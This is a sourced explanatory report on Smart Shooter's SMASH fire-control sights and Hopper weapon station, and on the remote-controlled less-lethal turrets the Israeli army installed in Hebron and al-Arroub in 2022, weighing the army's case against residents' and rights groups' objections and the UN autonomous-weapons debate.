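# Smart Shooter's SMASH gun sights and the robotic turrets in Hebron and al-Arroub

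## Smart Shooter and how a SMASH sight controls a shot

Smart Shooter is an Israeli arms company that makes the SMASH line of computerised gun sights. A SMASH sight films the scene in front of the rifle, follows a target the soldier has picked, and holds back the shot until the bullet is likely to hit. It is a type of fire-control system, a device that works out where a weapon must point and helps to time the shot. Such systems have been used on tanks and warplanes for decades but are still rare on rifles. The Israeli army began issuing the sights to its infantry in 2018, and American, British and German forces use them too, largely against small drones. The company also makes a remote weapon station, a motorised gun mount with cameras that an operator aims and fires from somewhere else. In 2022 the Israeli army mounted the company's remote-controlled turrets over a checkpoint in Hebron and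 over the al-Arroub refugee camp, both in the occupied West Bank, to fire sponge-tipped bullets and tear gas at crowds.

### Origins and use by the Israeli army

Michal Mor and Avshalom Ehrlich founded Smart Shooter in 2011 at Kibbutz Yagur, near Haifa. They had met about ten years earlier in the missile division of Rafael Advanced Defense Systems, Israel's state-owned weapons maker. In a March 2026 Globes interview, *Bringing air force precision fire to light weapons*, Mor traced the idea to the 2006 Lebanon war and to Operation Cast Lead, the Gaza offensive of 2008–09. She said Israel could put a missile through a chosen window from far away, while its infantrymen went into combat with iron sights. The founders wanted to give rifles the kind of precision that engineers had given missiles.

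The Defence Ministry's weapons-development directorate worked on the sight with them. Major Yoav, a directorate officer whom the army identifies only by first name, described a test in Ynetnews' *IDF shooters get 'smart' gun sight to increase accuracy*. Shooting instructors and new recruits had to hit a target with their first bullet while in motion, and only the instructors succeeded. With the new sight, which the army calls Dagger, all of them scored above 70%. The army ran a pilot in three infantry brigades, and in 2018 the ministry ordered 2,250 sights for delivery by 2020, according to Who Profits, an Israeli research centre that campaigns against corporate involvement in the occupation. Ynetnews put the first batch at 2,000. Defense Update, a trade publication, reported that serial production started with a few hundred.

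The sight went into operation at the Gaza fence, where Palestinians began weekly protests, known as the Great March of Return, in March 2018. Some people in Gaza sent kites and balloons carrying incendiaries across the border. The army's own account, IDF (2023), dates the first operational sight to the effort to shoot these down, and Lappin's *IDF rapidly developing non-lethal systems for Gaza border* reported the same use. Who Profits writes that the sights came into use "during" the demonstrations but describes no shot at a demonstrator, so the firm evidence from the fence concerns objects in the air. Globes' *IDF unveils electro-optic sight to intercept incendiary balloons* reported in April 2019 that the army had wanted the sight for its infantry long before the balloons came, so this use was a change of purpose. Mor recalled that the engineers had to change the software significantly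 because the targets were against open sky, at difficult angles, and moved in unfamiliar ways. She credits that work with making the company ready for drones.

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the sight became common infantry equipment. By that December the army said "thousands" were in use in the war, and reported that soldiers from one Golani brigade battalion had shot down seven explosive-carrying drones within seconds. Boguslavsky (2023), in *Smash Sights Used by IDF Infantry Units Fighting in Gaza*, also identified the sight in army photographs of Maglan, a commando unit, on a raid in the north of the Strip. Soldiers also used the sight against people, and Mor's own example of its value is a wounded soldier who used it on 7 October to hold off a squad of attackers a few dozen metres away.

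The sights had meanwhile become lighter, from 1,185 g for the model in Smart Shooter's sales brochure *SMASH 2000* (2021) to 740 g for the SMASH 3000. The company sells the same sight under more than one name. Wasserbly's *AUSA 2022* (2022) notes that the SMASH 3000 is also the SMASH 2000L, and sUAS News' *Smart Shooter Receives Follow-on U.S. Marine Corps Contract for SMASH 2000LE* (2026) gives SMASH 3000SA as another name for the 2000LE.

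Smart Shooter's brochures carry a chart of first-round hits on moving targets at 100 m, fired standing and without support. Trainees and experienced shooters alike hit 80% of the time with SMASH and at most 20% with an ordinary red-dot sight. The army's claim that the sight "quadruples" a soldier's chances matches that ratio. But Smart Shooter labels the figures "sample test results", gives no number of shooters or shots, and has printed the same chart in 2021, 2024 and 2026 for sights of different generations. The sight plausibly improves accuracy, given how it works, but the claims about how much come only from the company and its first customer.

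### One shot, step by step

The soldier looks through a clear optic onto which the computer projects markers, or at a video image by night. When the soldier holds down a button near the front of the weapon, the camera sends images to the computer, and the software draws a rectangle around every potential target in view. The soldier places the sight on one of them and releases the button to lock it as the target. The sight then circles the target's centre of mass and tracks it as it moves, "even through a crowd", according to Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2024).

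When the soldier squeezes the trigger, the rifle usually doesn't fire immediately. A part built into a replacement grip stops the trigger short, which Major Yoav described as a "barrier". The soldier keeps pressing and moves the rifle towards the aim point that the computer displays. When the barrel points where the computer has calculated it should, the barrier gives way and the rifle fires. "I just hold down the trigger" and line up the crosshairs, a demonstrator explained in Task & Purpose's *The Army is adopting a 'guaranteed hit' smart fire control system*. Smart Shooter used to call the part the Fire Block Mechanism, but its *SMASH 3000* (2026) calls it the Fire Timing Mechanism.

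The soldier starts the search, chooses the target, moves the barrel and decides whether to pull the trigger. The software proposes targets, tracks the chosen one, calculates the ballistics and times the shot. Pulling an ordinary trigger is a command to fire immediately, but with SMASH it is closer to giving the software permission to fire, which lasts as long as the soldier holds the trigger. The soldier can also switch the sight off with a slight shake of the weapon, according to the army, and then use the optic as a plain reflex sight.

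Mor insists that this "is not an autonomous system". The company also told Lappin (2022), of the defence publisher Janes, that SMASH works automatically, not autonomously, though its home page, Smart Shooter's *It's not a standard rifle Optic*, advertises "an automatic targeting and firing system". The distinction is fair for the rifle sight, since the gun cannot fire in this sequence without a finger on the trigger. The company and rights groups disagree about whether it settles the matter for a gun on a tower.

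The sequence also doesn't check who the target is. At the end of 2023, the army was still planning to add a way for soldiers to recognise their own troops through the sight. Smart Shooter promised in its 2021 brochure that SMASH "avoids collateral damage by only hitting designated targets". That claim is about stray bullets, and if the soldier designates the wrong person, the sight makes hitting that person more likely.

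### The logic of the release

The company's US patent, *Firearm, aiming system therefor, method of operating the firearm* (Ehrlich, 2018), gives the fullest public description of how the computer times the shot. It defines an "epsilon area", a patch around the locked point on the target. A "firing decision module" compares this patch with where the gun is pointing, after correcting for range, ballistics and movement. The module enables the shot if the corrected aim is inside the patch while the shooter is pressing the trigger, and the trigger stays blocked if the aim is outside it.

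The computer can vary the size of the patch. It can allow a large one when the target is close, the wind is light and the shooter is steady, and demand a small one when the target is distant or the barrel is shaking. Ehrlich expresses this tolerance as a share of the target's outline. At 100% the aim may fall anywhere on the target, at 50% the permitted area is half as big, and at 150% it is one and a half times the size of the target. The computer can tighten the tolerance when other things are moving in the background, since these may be civilians or friendly soldiers. It can also loosen it. One version in the patent, meant for suppressing fire, fires a shot every few hundred milliseconds while the trigger is held down, even with no target in view. Whether the rifle fires only when it will hit therefore depends on settings that someone chooses.

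In the patent, Ehrlich also describes features beyond the shot sequence above. One is automatic locking, including a system that moves on to the nearest potential target after each shot. In a "non-lock on mode", the shooter marks nothing, and the computer permits fire only at things it classes as suspicious because of their movement, heat or muzzle flash. He also describes face recognition and a robot-mounted gun whose target is selected remotely by video. In the Canadian version of the patent, Ehrlich claims a mechanism that can actively move the trigger or hammer, as well as one that only releases it. Smart Shooter does not necessarily sell these features. Inventors write patents broadly to keep competitors out, and the rifle brochures list only three main modes: a plain aiming dot, assisted fire by day and assisted fire by night.

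The patent helps explain Mor's trouble with the balloons. To measure how fast a target is moving, the software must separate the target's motion from the wobble of the rifle. Ehrlich's preferred method compares both with fixed objects in the picture, such as a building, a rock or a tree, so the barrel needs no motion sensors. Open sky has no such objects, which is probably part of why the move from ground targets to balloons needed new software.

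### Aiming ahead of a moving target

A bullet takes time to arrive, and the target uses that time to go somewhere else. Suppose a drone crosses the shooter's view at 15 m/s, at a distance of 200 m, and the bullet averages 800 m/s on the way. (Both speeds are assumptions, chosen to give round numbers.)

Time of flight: 200 m ÷ 800 m/s = 0.25 s

Movement of the drone in that time: 15 m/s × 0.25 s = 3.75 m

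The shooter must therefore aim 3.75 m ahead of the drone. That is more than ten times the width of a hobby quadcopter about 35 cm across, and the shooter has to judge the distance against empty air. The bullet also falls about 30 cm below the line of the barrel in a quarter of a second, and the computer has to correct for this drop.

A camera measures the drone's motion as an angle per second, here about 4.3 degrees, so the computer needs the range to calculate the lead. The patent lists several ways to find the range, such as using a laser rangefinder or comparing the target's size in the picture with its known real size. If the computer's range is 10% too short, the lead is also 10% too short, and the bullet passes some 37 cm from the drone's centre and misses it completely. At 100 m, the same error makes the bullet pass about 19 cm from the centre, close to the drone's edge.

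The shooter's unsteady hand is another source of error. At 200 m a 35 cm drone spans about a tenth of a degree, and no standing shooter can hold a rifle that still for long. The muzzle wanders across the correct line of aim, and a shooter who waits to see it cross before pulling the trigger fires too late. If the shooter is already holding the trigger down, the computer can release the shot as the barrel comes onto the line. This timing is probably most of what the sight adds for a poor marksman.

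Smart Shooter lowered its stated daytime range for the SMASH 3000 against small drones from 200 m in March 2024 to 100 m in February 2026. It did not explain the change, and the newer brochure advertises "superior performance in lock, track, and hit ranges". The worked example is therefore at the older limit and well beyond the newer one. The SMASH AD, a version with a built-in laser rangefinder that the Dutch military ordered, has a daytime range of 250 m, according to Lappin's 2022 report.

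### The Hopper, a sight on a motorised mount

In July 2020 the company announced the SMASH Hopper, its remote weapon station. It combines an ordinary assault rifle and the SMASH software with a motorised unit that pans and tilts the gun, a remote trigger, and a control unit that lets the operator work from a safe distance. It fits on a tripod, a mast, a light vehicle or a robot. The mount turns through a full circle and tilts from 30 degrees below the horizontal to 70 above. Its top speed is 20 degrees a second, or 40 as an option, which is easily enough to follow the drone in the example, which moves at 4.3 degrees a second.

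The Hopper's software also does more before the shot. Smart Shooter lists "automatic scanning and target detection", so the station can search an area without anyone steering the camera. It can take targets from other sensors too. Shephard's *Smartshooter seeks US military interest in remote control fire control stations* describes a Hopper linked to a radar, which widens the field of view well beyond the gun's camera. A rifleman sees the scene with his own eyes before he sees the rectangles, but a Hopper operator may first see a target on a screen after the software has detected it.

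The company's published ranges for the rifle sight and the Hopper compare as follows.

| Product and brochure date | Ground targets, day | Ground targets, night | Small drones, day | Small drones, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMASH 3000 rifle sight, March 2024 | 300 m | not given | 200 m | not given |
| SMASH 3000 rifle sight, February 2026 | 300 m | not given | 100 m | not given |
| Hopper, standard, December 2024 | 500 m | 200 m | 300 m | 100 m |
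| Hopper, enhanced night vision, December 2024 | 800 m | 500 m | 600 m | 250 m |
| Hopper 5000, May 2026 | 800 m | 500 m | 600 m | 250 m |

The ranges in the last two rows are the same, but the company labels them differently. The December 2024 edition of Smart Shooter's *SMASH HOPPER* lists them under "Lock / Track / Shoot", while its *SMASH HOPPER 5000*, from May 2026, lists them under "Lock & Track". A rifle bullet will not necessarily hit a drone at every distance at which the software can track it.

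Sources also differ on the Hopper's weight. Lappin's *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station* gave 15 kg at the launch, and The Jerusalem Post (2026) repeated that figure in May 2026, when the Defence Ministry ordered Hoppers for use against drones on the northern border. Mor says it weighs less than 20 kg. The brochures of 2024 and 2026 all give a total of "up to 25" kg. The difference may come from the tripod, battery and other fittings, but the company does not break down the total.

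The December 2024 edition of Smart Shooter's *SMASH HOPPER* brochure lists a "dual-mode target engagement cycle: Automatic & Manual". The March 2024 and May 2026 editions list the same two modes. None of the three explains what is automatic, and neither does the current product page, Smart Shooter's *SMASH Hopper 5000*. Defense Update says that on the rifle sight, the user holds the trigger in automatic mode and the computer times the shot, while in manual mode the user bypasses the computer. The Hopper's modes may well be the same. But "engagement cycle" could also cover searching and locking, and because the Hopper's mount scans by itself and has motors to turn the gun, an automatic cycle could leave the operator much less to do than a rifleman does. Company sources told Lappin at the launch that hardware and software safeguards ensure that only the operator can fire the Hopper. If the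 safeguards work as described, the Hopper cannot fire on its own, but it remains unclear how much the operator has to do before the shot.

At an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2023, the company showed a less-lethal version of the Hopper that could be used on crowds and is meant to subdue people without killing them. According to the company's announcement in Aviation & Defence Universe (2023), this version fires less-lethal ammunition and aims at the lower parts of the target. Ehrlich's earlier patent describes a similar feature, in which choosing between a "lethal mode" and a "non-lethal mode" changes where on the body the system locks.

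## The turrets in Hebron and al-Arroub and the case made for them

In September 2022, the Israeli army mounted a remote-controlled turret over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, five months before Smart Shooter showed its less-lethal Hopper in Abu Dhabi. The Israeli daily Haaretz reported it on 24 September. AURDIP, a French association of academics that campaigns for Palestinian rights, carries the full article as *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*. Smart Shooter built the turret, which could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, and the army described it as a pilot. Israel National News, citing Haaretz, wrote that the army had installed it the week before and that soldiers controlled it from off the site.

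On 6 October a photographer for the Associated Press (AP) photographed two more guns, on a guard tower above the al-Arroub refugee camp. AP reported on them that month and again on 16 November, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*. Each turret had a camera lens and a gun barrel, and nobody stood beside it. Soldiers inside a guard tower, perhaps only a few metres from the guns, chose the targets and fired remotely by pressing a button.

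### The two places

Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization divided Hebron in January 1997. The Palestinian Authority took control of 80% of the city, and Israel kept full control of the rest, known as H2 (UN humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, *The isolation of Palestinians in the Israeli-controlled area of Hebron city continues*, 2017). According to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), about 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live in H2.

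Shuhada Street, in H2, was once a busy centre of Palestinian life. Israel shut the road after a settler, Baruch Goldstein, killed 29 worshippers at the Ibrahimi Mosque in 1994, and later limited access to residents. Issa Amro, a Hebron activist, told MintPress News that around 300 families used the checkpoint every day (ZNetwork republished the report as *Israel Using Palestinians as Lab Rats With AI Powered Gun at Checkpoint*). The families pass through turnstiles under at least 24 cameras, and in 2022 witnesses told Amnesty International of a new face-recognition system there. The army meant the turret for demonstrations, but on most days the people beneath it are residents going to school, work or the shops.

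Al-Arroub is a crowded camp on a hillside in the southern West Bank, north of Hebron. Young Palestinians there threw stones and firebombs at soldiers, and a 19-year-old student said soldiers stormed the camp almost every night. In the spring of 2022, Palestinian attackers killed 19 people inside Israel, and the army stepped up its arrest raids across the territory. By mid-November, the violence had killed more than 130 Palestinians in the West Bank, in its deadliest year since 2006.

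### Conflicts between the reports

Haaretz wrote that the system was only in Hebron. That may have been true on 24 September, since the earliest dated evidence of the al-Arroub turrets is the photograph taken 12 days later. AP's November story said the Hebron system was installed "about a month ago", which cannot be right, because Haaretz had already reported it in September. AP most likely reused wording from its October coverage.

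The reports also disagree about the ammunition. After Haaretz published its story, the army clarified that the system would use only sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot. MintPress wrote that the weapon was only "capable" of firing them, which the army had not said. At al-Arroub, however, residents told AP that the turrets had repeatedly covered the camp in tear gas, and the army listed tear gas among the things the system fired. The army also told AP that the system was still being tested, so either the promise applied only to Hebron or the army dropped it within weeks.

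It is harder to establish whether the turrets were in use. In its fullest account, IDF's *New Remote-Controlled System for Non-Lethal Means* (2022), published on 7 October, the army wrote that it was still examining where to deploy the system and that the one in Hebron was "not being used operationally at this stage". Two guns were already on the tower at al-Arroub the day before. Ten days after the army's account, Min's *Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets*, a Euronews report produced with AP, quoted the student from al-Arroub as having seen the turrets fire tear gas several times.

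The two accounts can both be true, because the army denied operational use only for Hebron. It may have authorised use at al-Arroub in the days after the statement, or it may not count firing during a trial as operational use. None of these reports describes a shot from the Hebron turret. The firing at al-Arroub is much better supported, because several residents described it and the army, when AP asked, defended the system without denying that it had fired.

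Two organisations report turrets in Bethlehem as well. Who Profits lists a watchtower overlooking the Aida refugee camp in the city, alongside Hebron and al-Arroub, but gives no date or details. Human Rights Watch's *Palestinian Forum Highlights Threats of Autonomous Weapons*, from June 2023, mentions turrets "recently installed in Hebron and Bethlehem", but illustrates this with AP's photograph of al-Arroub. Al-Arroub lies between the two cities, so Human Rights Watch may have meant that camp.

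A different remote-controlled weapon may also have caused confusion. The army had earlier put it on the separation wall in Bethlehem, where it sprayed protesters with a foul-smelling liquid called skunk water, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army installs new, remote-controlled weapon atop separation wall*. A Smart Shooter turret at Aida is possible, but the evidence is much weaker than for the other two sites.

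### The unidentified model

No source identifies the turrets as SMASH Hoppers, although the less-lethal Hopper that Smart Shooter showed in February 2023 sounds much like what the army had installed. Smart Shooter sells the Hopper for urban areas and offers it on a fixed mast. The army calls the weapon in the turrets a "Remote Controlled Non-Lethal Means Delivery System" and names neither a maker nor a model. Who Profits describes the Hopper separately, as a weapon station that the army has fitted to its David light armoured vehicles.

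One piece of evidence suggests that the turret in Hebron is not the Hopper. Vice's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank* reported that Smart Shooter's website did not advertise it, though the site did advertise two others, both low-profile mounts for an assault rifle. Asia Business Daily's *Israel installs 'AI Robot Machine Gun' at Checkpoints* called the weapon the "Smash Machine Gun", and Who Profits also refers to "machine guns". Both names are misleading because the weapon fires gas and sponge-tipped bullets.

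The turrets could be an early less-lethal Hopper, or a separate product built for the army. Until someone identifies them, the Hopper's published ranges, turning speeds and "automatic" mode are not evidence of what the turrets can do.

### The army's and the company's case

The army says it developed the system to deal with "violent riots", in which people throw stones and Molotov cocktails or open fire, while reducing the risk to everyone involved. Its argument begins with distance, because a soldier inside a tower is much safer than one facing a firebomb in the street and has more than a few seconds to decide how to react. Michal Mor, Smart Shooter's chief executive, told AP that keeping soldiers away from violence reduces casualties. She presumably meant on both sides, because a soldier who is not in danger has less reason to fire live ammunition in self-defence.

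The second argument for the turrets is that a person makes the decision. Mor said that there is always "a man in the loop" who decides whether a target is legitimate, and that a person also selects the munition. The army says that only soldiers with specific training and authorisation may operate the system, under standing procedures that take account of the threat. Neither accepts that the turret is autonomous, although Min's report calls it that. The student at al-Arroub said that a soldier "presses a button or something and it fires by itself". This may not contradict Mor. If the turret works like the rifle sight, the operator presses the trigger and the computer times the shot, so a person watching from below would see a gun aim and fire with nobody near it.

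Accuracy is probably the strongest point in the turrets' favour. A sponge-tipped bullet is far more dangerous to the head than to the thigh, and a tired or frightened soldier with a hand-held launcher can easily aim for the thigh and hit the head. With a turret, the operator marks one person on the screen, and the system helps direct the shot at "less sensitive areas" of the body. Mor said that soldiers can follow particular people in a crowd and lock on to particular body parts, and that the system fires only after calculating for factors such as wind and distance.

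Mor went too far, however, when she told Min that "none of the bystanders can be hit". The army claimed only that the system "reduces the likelihood of inaccurate fire". The computer controls when the projectile leaves the barrel, and a sponge-tipped bullet is slow. Suppose it flies at 75 m/s towards somebody 40 m away who is running across the line of fire at 3 m/s. (All three figures are assumptions, for illustration.)

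Time of flight: 40 m ÷ 75 m/s = 0.53 s

Movement of the runner in that time: 3 m/s × 0.53 s = 1.6 m

The computer can aim 1.6 m ahead of a steady runner, but it can't predict that the runner will stop or crouch, or that someone else will step into the way. A hand-held launcher has the same problem and no computer to help with aiming, so the turret may still be more accurate. But neither Mor nor the army gave figures for the turret's accuracy with sponge-tipped bullets, and the hit rates in Smart Shooter's brochures are for rifles.

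The turrets' accuracy also does little to justify using them to fire tear gas, which most of the accounts from al-Arroub describe. Even if an operator lands a canister exactly where he wants it, the gas will still drift into the nearest houses. The army's case for firing gas from the turrets rests mainly on soldiers' safety and better supervision.

The army says the system improves commanders' oversight of soldiers. It doesn't explain how, but the claim is plausible, because an officer could watch a turret operator's screen but can't look through the sights of a soldier in an alley. The army has not said whether it keeps the video. If it does, investigators could also review each shot afterwards.

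Finally, an army spokesman told Haaretz that the plan "does not include remote control of live gunfire", and the army's statement of 7 October repeated this. The restriction mattered because the army already had a remote-controlled system in Gaza that could fire live ammunition. The army added that its operational, technical, health and legal bodies had reviewed the new system and cleared it for use "in certain contexts", under strict conditions. The statement didn't include the health review's findings or the conditions, so outsiders can't check whether soldiers at al-Arroub followed those conditions.

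The general argument has some support outside the army and the company. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who was then vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told AP that automated systems could reduce violence because they aim better and have no emotions. He also warned that, without international rules, such systems would eventually use deadly force. His point about emotion applies only partly to these turrets, because the army says a soldier still decides whom to shoot.

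### What happened after 2022

There is almost no public record of the turrets after 2022. The army declined to tell AP whether it planned to install them elsewhere in the West Bank. eNCA's *West Bank Palestinians 'exhausted' by omnipresent Israeli surveillance* reports that the army did not comment when the news agency AFP asked about the system in early 2024. No published source in English or Hebrew appears to give the pilot's results or to report that the army ended it, removed the turrets or formally adopted them. Local reporting in Arabic may include more. Who Profits still describes the turrets in the present tense, but its dated evidence for them is from 2022.

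A photo caption in OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Update #343* (2025) describes a checkpoint outside Shuhada Street in Hebron as "kept closed since 23 November 2025". This is the checkpoint with the turret. OCHA calls it CP 56, and Who Profits places the turret at the Bab al-Zawiya checkpoint on Shuhada Street, which it also numbers 56.

The caption overstates the closure, though. According to the text of the same update, Israeli forces closed the checkpoint intermittently, for six to nine hours a day between 23 and 26 November. They stopped people from entering the restricted area but still let them out. The closures affected about 800 residents and the pupils and teachers of a nearby school. From the same date, Israeli forces also kept a set of road gates around Hebron shut, which cut off al-Arroub and other places.

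The turrets may still be in use despite these closures, because soldiers can stop people from passing through a checkpoint and still operate a gun above it. In April, the UN office OCHA reported in *Movement and Access in the West Bank* (2026) that registered Palestinian residents still enter the restricted part of H2 through three main checkpoints, open from 07:00 to 20:00. Neither OCHA document mentions the turrets, but both are mainly about access and violence, not the equipment on the towers. The May 2026 order for Hoppers doesn't settle the question either, since those are for use against drones. It is not publicly known whether the turrets in Hebron and al-Arroub are still there or still fire.

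## The objections of residents and rights groups, and the evidence on each

In al-Arroub, residents complain mostly about the gas. "We don't open the window, we don't open the door," the shopkeeper Hussein al-Muzyeen told AP, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran. Residents also said the turrets fire without warning. Kamel Abu Hishesh, the 19-year-old student who watched them fire, called them "even faster than the soldiers". He told Min that the gas can reach the far end of the camp and that a soldier may fire on seeing "a little boy".

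Issa Amro told Haaretz, in an article that AURDIP carries, that any failure of the Hebron turret could hurt many people because hundreds pass under it. He told AP that residents fear that someone will misuse or hack the weapon in a potentially lethal situation, and that nobody will be held accountable. He also accuses Israel of testing weapons on Palestinians for its arms industry.

Dror Sadot, spokeswoman for the Israeli rights group B'Tselem, told AP that Israel was using technology "to control the civil population" and that even sponge-tipped bullets can kill. Omar Shakir, then Human Rights Watch's Israel and Palestine director, argued that lawful policing of a complex situation takes human judgement, and that a system like this removes some of it. He called this "digital dehumanization". In its 2023 statement, Human Rights Watch listed the turrets among Israel's moves towards autonomous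 weapons. It warned that such weapons could automate uses of force that are often already unlawful, and called for a treaty.

### Injuries from sponge-tipped bullets and gas

No published report appears to describe anyone injured by one of the turrets, so the evidence on injury comes from cases in which police and soldiers shot people with similar ammunition from other weapons.

*Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) pooled 26 studies of rubber bullets, plastic bullets and similar rounds. The studies covered 1,984 people, of whom 53 died and 300 suffered permanent disability. The harm depended heavily on where the projectile struck, with 261 of 310 eye injuries ending in permanent blindness but only 7 of 738 limb injuries leaving a permanent disability.

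The totals are weak evidence about the turrets' sponge-tipped bullets. None of the review's Israeli and Palestinian studies covers them, and most of those studies concern rubber-coated metal bullets, which are much denser. The review was part of a project by Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups. Their follow-up, *Lethal in Disguise 2* (2022), added 2,190 people from the medical literature of 2016–2021. Twelve of them died, all from metal projectiles, and metal birdshot in Kashmir accounted for 76% of the people killed or injured.

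The evidence from East Jerusalem is much more relevant. Israeli police there switched in July 2014 from a blue sponge-tipped bullet to a black one that is twice as hard and heavy, according to *Injuries caused by sponge bullets in East Jerusalem* (2016), by the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI). By February 2016, ACRI had collected 30 testimonies from injured people. More than 12 residents had lost an eye, about half of them children, and a black bullet had killed 16-year-old Muhammad Sunqrat in September 2014. The medical reviews missed his death, which suggests that they undercount the harm from these rounds.

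The police told ACRI that they had fired 57,000 sponge-tipped bullets in two years, mainly in East Jerusalem. That is at least one lost eye for about every 4,750 rounds. The risk per shot is low, but the rate includes shots that missed and leaves out any injuries ACRI didn't hear about. It also may not apply to the turrets, since the army hasn't said which model of bullet they fire. +972 Magazine reported in May 2015 that the army planned to use a similar projectile in the West Bank.

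These cases both support and limit the argument that the turrets are safer because they are more accurate. *Sponge-tipped bullets cause serious injuries to East Jerusalem children*, by DCIP, the Palestinian branch of Defense for Children International, reports that police rules already prohibited firing the bullets at children and required officers to aim at the lower body. But an ACRI lawyer said in Gulf Times' *Israeli sponge bullets leave painful legacy* that most of the wounded had head injuries. If officers aimed at legs and missed, a better sight would have saved some of those eyes. *Lethal in Disguise 2* gives this some support, noting that stress makes shooters considerably less accurate with such weapons, and a turret operator is under less stress.

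A more accurate sight doesn't protect a child whom an officer chose to shoot. DCIP says in *Sponge-tipped bullet fired by Israeli forces blinds boy in left eye* that the children who lost their sight in East Jerusalem had taken no part in confrontations. The value of the turret's accuracy depends heavily on how many of the injuries came from bad aim and how many from bad decisions, which the published accounts don't show.

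The ammunition also has range limits. According to *Lethal in Disguise 2*, a sponge round has a minimum range of 10–15 m, below which it hits too hard, and a maximum effective range of 50 m. A turret fixed over a checkpoint can't move back as a soldier with a launcher can, and people walk directly beneath the one in Hebron. The software could block shots at anyone too close, but neither the army nor Smart Shooter says that it does.

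The sponge round is also slow, taking 0.53 s to cover 40 m at the 75 m/s assumed earlier. *Penetrating injury to the chest by an attenuated energy projectile*, a medical case report, lists similar speeds of 73 m/s for a rubber bullet and 69 m/s for a plastic one, so the assumption is realistic.

Movement of a person walking at 1.5 m/s: 1.5 m/s × 0.53 s = 0.8 m

A bystander at an ordinary walking pace can therefore step fully into the path of the round after it has left the barrel. The round also drops about 1.4 m on the way, so the computer must aim high and needs the right distance. If its estimate is 10% too long, a level shot lands about 14 cm too high, enough to turn a hit on the upper thigh into one on the groin. (This ignores air resistance.)

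A trial could measure how often the system hits the legs it aims at, but neither Smart Shooter nor the army appears to have published any test of SMASH with sponge-tipped bullets. Even occasional misses matter a great deal, because it takes little force to blind an eye. Fierz (2024), in *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, notes that authorities originally approved crowd-control projectiles at energies thought too low to penetrate the eye, but a blow can blind an eye without penetrating it.

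Better aim would also prevent only some of the injuries from tear gas. *Violence Against Black Lives Matter Protestors*, a review of injuries at the American protests of 2020, cites a survey of 5,131 people exposed to chemical irritants. Two died and 58 suffered permanent disabilities. Better aim might have prevented the 18 disabilities caused by canister strikes, but the other 40 were lasting respiratory, skin or psychiatric conditions, which depend on exposure to the gas.

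Israel's earlier tear-gas drones had the same problem. The army used them widely at the 2018 Gaza protests. Their cameras let the operator see what is below, but a UN commission found that one dropped gas on a clearly marked field hospital, according to *The Gaza Strip and Israel*, by INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights.

The UN human rights office's *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2020) covers soldiers who act as police, including outside their own country. Under it, they may use force only when strictly necessary, must try to minimise its effect on bystanders, and may cause only incidental harm that is strictly proportionate. Al-Muzyeen's closed windows are evidence of an effect on people who weren't the target. Whether that effect was proportionate depends on what was happening in the street each time, which the public accounts don't establish.

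### Who decides to fire

Nobody who has described the turrets says that they choose their own targets. Abu Hishesh said the gun "fires by itself", but in his account a soldier presses a button first. He was probably describing the moment of firing, which the computer may time, while Mor was probably describing the choice of target. With gas, the soldier may have aimed and fired without the computer timing the shot.

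Shakir's objection doesn't depend on the gun firing on its own. A stone-thrower may drop the stone and raise his hands a second after the soldier locks on, and under the UN guidance force must stop as soon as it is no longer necessary. A soldier watching closely could presumably let go of the trigger. But he sees the street through a camera and probably sees and hears less of it than a soldier standing there, though he is also safer and less hurried. These differences could make his judgement better or worse, and nobody has published evidence either way.

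Amro's fear of hacking is reasonable in principle, because human control also depends on the link between the operator and the gun. The Hebron turret's operators work off-site, so it presumably needs a longer connection than the turrets at al-Arroub, which would give more chances to interfere with it. Lappin reported that the Hopper can connect to a command system by cable or wirelessly, but the turrets may be a different product. No one has publicly reported a turret being hacked, and the army hasn't described how it protects the turrets.

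Diplomats in Geneva have been working on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that bears on the dispute. They meet as the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, under a UN treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) described such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to a UN transcript, Nigeria's delegate said in 2026 that this meant intervention by the human operating the system.

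Near the end of the August and September 2026 session, the Chair said that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it "is capable of", whatever its designers intended, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The Chair also said that giving a system a category and letting it choose targets within that category counts towards making the weapon autonomous, while soldiers picking out a particular group themselves does not.

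By the company's account, the turret falls outside this definition because a soldier picks each person. But Mor's assurance of a "man in the loop" describes how soldiers use the turret, which doesn't settle whether it meets the Chair's test of what the machine could do. If the software could pick out anybody who raised an arm and fire at them unaided, the turret would meet this part of the definition even if the army never switched that function on. Nobody has published the turret's specifications, so outsiders can't rule out this capability, but there is no evidence for it either.

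The turret would probably fall outside the definition anyway, even with nobody at the controls, because it fires gas and sponge-tipped rounds and the 2026 draft includes the words "with lethal force". Israel's delegate welcomed that addition, according to another United Nations transcript. A state could reply that sponge-tipped rounds have killed people, but it would be arguing against the ordinary meaning of "lethal force".

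The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found the draft too narrow in a different respect. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) criticised the lack of any ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC warned that such weapons could spread to law enforcement, where they would probably breach the rule that force is a last resort. It proposed banning those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, but this would not cover a gun whose operator selects every target. Human Rights Watch may be right that the turrets are a step towards autonomous weapons, but on the public evidence they are remote-controlled weapons with automated aiming.

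### Warnings, records and face recognition

AP printed no reply from the army to the claim that the turrets fire without warning. The army's unpublished conditions for using the system may require a warning. Even half a minute's notice before the turrets fire gas would let parents bring children indoors and shut the windows.

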